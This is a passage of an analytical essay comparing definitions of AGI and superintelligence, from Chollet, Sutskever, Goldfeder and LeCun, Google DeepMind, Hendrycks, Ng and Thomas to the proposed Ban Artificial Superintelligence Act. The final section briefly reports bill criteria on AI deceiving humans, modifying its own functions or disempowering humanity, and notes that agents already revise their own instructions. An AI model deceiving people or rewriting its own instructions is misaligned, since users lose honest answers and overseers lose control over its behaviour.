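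Another problem is that learning curves can cross. Chen imagines one student who starts fast but slows down near the end, and another who starts slowly but is faster over the last tenth. Chollet fixes a level of skill in advance and compares the experience needed to reach it. This gives a definite result, but the choice of level can determine which learner ranks higher. In the chemistry example, Q reaches a score of 50 after about 51 hours and L after about 97. If the level is 70 instead, L needs about 171 hours and Q never reaches it. A fair report would give the experience needed to reach each of several levels.

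Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the prediction. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a milder view. It accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

### What a test of superhuman learning would need

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn some unfamiliar games. To show that a system is a superhuman learner in general, a test would have to be broader and much harder. The ARC games are short because people must be able to finish each one within about 20 minutes. Once a system scores 100%, the test can't measure how much better it could do. The test should also compare the system with the best human learners available, not the median player.

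The tasks must be unfamiliar to both the system and its developers. Chollet suggested that developers train a system on a known game, and that an independent examiner then give it several variants the developers have never seen. The variants must differ enough that the best strategy for the original game fails. The examiner measures how much practice the system needs on each. A test for a superhuman learner should include subjects that take people months to learn, such as a simulated chemistry with invented laws.

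The hardest condition to meet is probably that the model and the people it is compared with have equal prior knowledge. A language model has read far more chemistry than any person. Testing with invented laws removes much of this advantage, though a model that knows many real theories may still guess the form of an invented one. The examiner could also train a model from scratch on material that omits the relevant subjects, which is in effect how the small ARC models are trained. That would test the learning algorithm rather than the product people use.

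The examiner also has to count experience in the same units for everyone. Suppose the best of 100 trained chemists needs 400 simulated experiments to predict 80% of reactions correctly, and the machine needs 40. The machine is ten times as sample-efficient at that level in that subject. If the chemist needs 1,000 experiments to reach 95% and the machine needs 2,000, the machine is only half as efficient at the higher level. The examiner should report pages read and computing used separately, because a machine can get by with fewer experiments by reading or computing more. Only a similar advantage across many unrelated subjects would justify calling the machine's learning capability superhuman.

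Finally, the ability has to last. A month later, after studying several other subjects, the chemist and the machine should take a new test on the invented chemistry without repeating the lessons. The machine could keep notes if the chemist may too, and a second run without notes would show how much its ability depends on them. The ARC tests don't include such a delay. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas. A system could do very well at those and still need to relearn the invented chemistry from the beginning.

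## Rival definitions of superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

Chollet's measure rewards efficient learning, but he was defining intelligence, not superintelligence. Starting in late 2025, some researchers described superintelligence by what a system can learn. Others still described it by performance but set a much higher standard, and two American politicians put a definition into a bill. Some of the definitions below are of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine at about the human level. They are included because a superintelligence would have to exceed the standard that AGI has to match.

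### Sutskever's 15-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 AlexNet paper that helped start the deep learning boom, was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to 25 November, he said that the term "AGI" had misled people. He said it arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as a chess program that can beat Kasparov but do nothing else, and so came to mean a machine that can do everything. Pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, seemed to promise such a machine because more of it improved a model at nearly everything. But Sutskever said a human being isn't an AGI in that sense, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

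Sutskever therefore asked how far along its learning a newly built superintelligence would be. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who doesn't know very much, and whose makers send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing such a system would include a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether by superintelligence he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job, and Sutskever answered "Yes."

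An ordinary 15-year-old can also learn almost any job in several years, though nobody lives long enough to learn them all. If "can learn every job" means any one chosen job, many teenagers come close to qualifying, and "superintelligent" has to refer to how fast or how well the system learns. If it means all jobs together, a machine that learns no faster than a person could qualify by having many copies that each learn different jobs. Sutskever didn't choose between these meanings. When Patel later asked whether a superintelligence would simply be extremely fast at learning, he replied that it would be very powerful, especially if it ran on a continent-sized computer cluster.

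Sutskever's learner also starts with more competence than Drexler's. Drexler's infant can't follow an instruction, but Sutskever's 15-year-old can read, reason and ask questions, which is enough for an employer to teach it in the usual way.

### Copies that merge what they learned

Patel saw two ways such a learner might go further. It might become better than people at AI research and improve its own learning algorithm, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Or the algorithm might stay the same while copies of the model learned different jobs and then combined what they had learned, as Patel had argued in June. People can't do this because they can't merge their minds. Sutskever agreed only that rapid economic growth was likely, and said it was hard to know how rapid.

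Suppose there are 1,000 jobs and each takes two working years, or 4,000 hours, to learn. A person would need 2,000 years to learn them all. If 1,000 copies of a model each learn a different job, no faster than a person would, they finish in two working years. If they are then merged successfully, the resulting model can do all 1,000 jobs, far more than anyone alive. Drexler's self-driving cars also pooled their experience, but they all practised the same task, so pooling only made them better at driving.

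Merging what the copies have learned is the difficult part. Genewein and colleagues list two methods. Copies can store everything they saw and did, so that other copies can train on it. If the copies are alike, they can also average the changes that learning makes to their parameters and share the result. Averaging can fail as training on mixed data did in the example of flat prices. If one copy learns that city flats cost 10,000 per square metre and another learns that village flats cost 2,000, the average is 6,000, which is 40% too low in the city and three times the right price in the village. A larger network can keep the two cases separate, though catastrophic forgetting remains a risk.

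Sharing records has its own weakness, because a record of someone else's decisions may not show what caused the results. A copy that reads a doctor's files might find that patients who received a certain drug died more often, and not realise that the doctor had deliberately given it only to the sickest.

Even a perfect merger would produce a model that does each job about as well as an experienced worker. That falls short of Bostrom's definition, which requires performance far above people's in virtually every domain. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and what they usually mean by the word. The merged model might also do better than its parts suggest, since it could notice connections between medicine, law and programming that three specialists would miss.

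### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) bases its definition entirely on learning. It sorts existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to learn tasks or do them "out of the box", and by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do.

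Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, avoid the word "general" because they think people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, plays far worse than a program that is not particularly hard to write, and people call him good because people in general are bad at chess. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible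 problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that machines should specialise too, because their resources are also limited. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem, and write that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. This resembles Drexler's plan for many specialised services, with a powerful learner to produce them.

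### Is learning easier to measure than performance?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on learning have a clear measure, the speed of adaptation, while definitions based on doing often have none. Checking whether a system can do everything would require an endless and growing list of tests. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI for this reason.

Measuring how fast a system learns a task requires measuring how well it does the task. To find that the learner L reaches 95 in chemistry after 429 hours, an examiner needs a clock, a record of the lessons and a chemistry exam. When performance is hard to judge, as with a chief executive's decisions, learning speed is at least as hard to judge.

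No one can test a system on an endless list of tasks, but under both kinds of definition an examiner can test it on a random sample. Suppose an examiner picks 100 tasks at random from all paid work and finds that a system outperforms people on 70. The true share is then probably between 61% and 79%, so the examiner can conclude that the system is better at most paid tasks. SAI is harder to confirm because it covers "any" task people can do. If a system could never learn 1% of tasks, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time, and the system would pass.

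The claim would be stronger if learning speed carried over from one task to another, because a few tests would then predict how quickly a system learns other tasks. It may carry over to some extent, but the argument for specialists is a reason to doubt this. If no method is best at everything, a system that learns quickly about proteins may be slow to learn to do laundry, so an examiner has to test both.

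The measure also leaves out the requirement that SAI exceed people. Speed alone would favour a learner such as Q, which reaches 58 in chemistry sooner than L but never passes 60. To test tasks that people can't do, the examiner would first have to know which ones are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "utility", and mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities.

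Performance is as measurable as learning speed. Goldfeder and colleagues' better argument against fixed lists of skills is that they are little help in predicting how a system will handle a task nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's ten-year standard

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the interview with Sutskever, Patel recalled it as requiring a system to do every job, which is a good deal more than "most economically valuable work".

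The charter's definition concerns performance and leaves open how a system acquired its abilities. The words "highly autonomous" may still imply that the system must be able to learn. An employee who forgets the job every evening and needs a new briefing every morning isn't very autonomous, even if they do good work each day.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by performance, but compare it with organisations instead of individuals. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group, perhaps ten times as fast. With 20,000 experts, that means producing more than 200,000 years of expert work in about one year.

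The experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without this condition the standard would keep rising, because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and then have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter standard, under which a large group of people could add nothing to what the system achieves alone. They decided against it, partly because even a very powerful system would need people to decide which results are worth having.

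Bostrom's 1998 definition did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. The DeepMind definition uses organisations of that kind as the benchmark for an ASI, and it allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies.

A system that outperforms the experts must learn from experiments, as the biologist in the earlier example does, or already know so much that it needs very few. The demand for speed is also hard to meet, because some experiments can't be hurried. A study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, unless a simulation can replace the patients. "Virtually all" presumably allows for such exceptions, but medicine has many of them.

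### Comparing AIXI with the right thing

The same paper puts AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, at the upper limit of machine intelligence, above any ASI. This ranking seems odd at first because an AIXI with no experience would fail a French exam that an ordinary chatbot passes.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with another learning algorithm, not a trained model. One fair comparison is between AIXI and an untrained network together with its training procedure. Both receive the same experience, and their scores include results from their whole lifetimes, including early mistakes. Another is between a trained model and an AIXI that has already received the same training data. Comparing a trained model with an AIXI that has no experience mostly measures the advantage of having read trillions of words.

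Suppose the task is to predict the next symbol in a repeating pattern. A trained network makes no mistakes on the test, while AIXI, starting with no data, makes four before it finds the pattern. But if the network made 5,000 mistakes in training before it learned the pattern, its lifetime total is 5,000, compared with four for AIXI. If AIXI receives the training data before the test, it makes no mistakes on the test either.

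A specialised algorithm can beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, even when both have had the same data. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is certain to win eventually as the tests become broader.

The remark also affects how to read Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI. They take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which covers a learner's whole life, but the contest with the experts tests what a system can do after training. An AIXI with no experience would lose that contest. They say they don't use the score literally, and the contest is probably the better guide to what they mean.

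### Memory as a tenth of intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, required both learning and performance. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, they divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
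- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. The tests include recalling the gist of a story, carrying out a procedure when given its name, and following a user's corrections over time without a reminder. GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored 0 out of 10 on it. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score rose from 27% to 57%, with mathematics rising from 4 to 10 points and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7.

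A system that stores nothing can score at most 90%, and only 100% counts as AGI. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that weighting all ten abilities equally understates this failure, and asked whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be called generally intelligent. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no lasting memory gets the same 90% as one that scores 90% in all ten, though an employer would find them very different to work with.

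Reynolds also wrote that many models use very long inputs or outside records to "fake" persistence. The word "fake" seems too harsh, at least for records, since people keep diaries too. Still, an examiner has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its records, and the scores could differ a lot.

Memory storage is only one part of learning capability. A system might remember every story for a year and still need a million games to become good at chess. The "adaptation" test, in which the test-taker works out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, comes closer to measuring quick learning. But Hendrycks and colleagues count it under reasoning, and a frozen model can pass it by using the feedback in its input. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition also doesn't state whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. OpenAI's definition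 is clearer on this because it specifies "highly autonomous" systems.

### Ng and Thomas on frozen models

Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether frozen models are intelligent. Ng calls them intelligent wherever their answers are consistently right. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, writes that many modern AI systems have "high competence but low intelligence".

For Ng, intelligence is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. A set of judges scores both the originals and the new ones, and the result is the largest gap that any judge finds:

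gap = max over judges *f* of |σ(*f*'s scores for the originals) − σ(*f*'s scores for the new examples)|

Here σ (sigma) is a summary of the scores, such as their average. Suppose one chemistry examiner gives model answers from a textbook an average of 0.95 and a machine's answers 0.93, while a second gives the model answers 0.90 and the machine's 0.84. The larger gap is 0.06, so the machine counts as intelligent in chemistry if the tolerance is 0.1, but not if it is 0.05. How the machine arrived at its answers is irrelevant, and Ng accepts that a system may qualify by memorising them.

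This works less well for superintelligence. If the originals are human experts' answers, a machine's much better answers would differ from them and get a worse result. Ng can avoid this by choosing "correct answers" as the concept, but the judges must then be able to recognise a correct answer. Ng acknowledges that judges can't reliably verify performance finer than their own margin of error.

Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as the ability to use that knowledge to solve problems. The knowledge has to come from a cycle of guessing, criticism and correction, and has to explain observations by unobserved causes. Thomas argues that prehistoric people had general intelligence, so its definition shouldn't refer to present-day human tasks. OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence by performance at economically valuable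 work, at which a Stone Age hunter would do badly.

Thomas compares language models to pocket calculators. Training can change a model's parameters, but the model's design fixes the range of things it could ever represent, and its mistakes during use usually don't change it at all. The same reasoning may also rule out general intelligence in people, since a brain with a fixed number of cells has a limited range of possible states too, but Thomas doesn't draw that conclusion.

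Although Thomas uses the word "competence" much as Drexler does, the paper's "intelligence" isn't learning capability. A student who masters a chemistry textbook in a week has learned fast but has created no new explanation. Thomas grants that AI systems can learn vast amounts of explanatory knowledge in training but still rates their intelligence as low. Conversely, a frozen system could create new knowledge and leave people to remember it, as GPT-5.6 Sol probably did when it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. It is debatable whether a proof counts as explanatory knowledge in Thomas's sense, but the model's inability to remember the proof doesn't settle the question, because Thomas requires lasting learning for AGI, not for intelligence.

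Ng and Thomas could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. Thomas describes the paper's definitions as conventions chosen to help research.

### A frozen expert and an untaught learner

The two systems in the table are more extreme than F and L. The frozen expert already performs far better than the best people in every field, but its parameters never change and it keeps no notes from one task to the next. The untaught learner has had no lessons, but it learns any job much faster than people do and would eventually surpass the best of them.

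| Definition | Frozen expert | Untaught learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's, as Patel put it | No, because it can't learn a job | Yes |
| SAI (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No, because it can't adapt | Yes, if it can also learn useful tasks that people can't do |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Yes, if it can work alone without notes | Not yet |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Only if a ten-year project fits into one input | Not yet |
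| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, 90% at most | Not yet |
| Intelligence (Ng) | Yes, in every field | Not yet |
| Intelligence (Thomas) | Yes, if it creates new explanations | Yes, if it creates new explanations |

Under Sutskever's definition and SAI, a learner that studied until it surpassed everyone at everything would stop being a superintelligence the day its developers froze it. This is hard to accept, because the frozen expert would not have lost any ability to do a job. Sutskever could reply that it would soon go out of date. Its knowledge of tax law would, though its arithmetic wouldn't, and it would still outperform everyone for some time.

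It is less strange that the learner does not yet qualify under the performance definitions, since people normally say that a medical student is not yet a doctor. This becomes awkward if the learner needs only a few weeks to qualify. A notebook could change several answers for the frozen expert. With good notes, the expert could carry results from one year of a project to the next and might then qualify as an ASI, even though its parameters would still be fixed.

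### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. People were using the word loosely at the time. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in the same week President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A criminal law needs a more exact definition, since violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

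*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the ban as counting a system as superintelligent if it either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both conditions concern performance, so a system that no longer learns could meet either one. The second doesn't require breadth, so a system that was very bad at chemistry and poetry could still meet it.

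*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching humans is roughly what others call AGI. Stan, Cappelletti and Roll Call all describe the bill itself as covering systems that exceed humans, and none mentions easy modification.

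That phrase would matter a lot for an untaught learner, because teaching might count as modification. L needs about 429 hours to reach an expert's score of 95 in one field. A single copy studying around the clock would need 49 years to do this in 1,000 fields, which is not easy. But 1,000 copies could do it in 18 days if they could merge what they learned. Without the phrase, L would be legal under the main definition on its first day but become illegal once it had learned enough.

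The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Helping with weapons and deceiving people are kinds of performance, and a frozen system can do both. Self-modification is the closest the bill comes to learning, but a program could rewrite itself to run on a cheaper computer without learning anything, and a system can learn while its basic rules stay fixed, as Turing pointed out in 1950. Whether L has this trait therefore depends on whether a change in its parameters counts as a change in its "functions".

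Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection has some force if the ban sets no minimum level for those traits. For example, a chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives a human, and many AI agents already revise their own instructions.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set its rules. Stan reports that the bill defines advanced AI as any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. This threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not how well the model performs or how fast it learns. The largest models of 2026 got much of their competence from large training runs, so for them the threshold is a reasonable substitute for a test of competence. It would work worst for a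 very efficient learner, which might surpass people in most fields with far less training.
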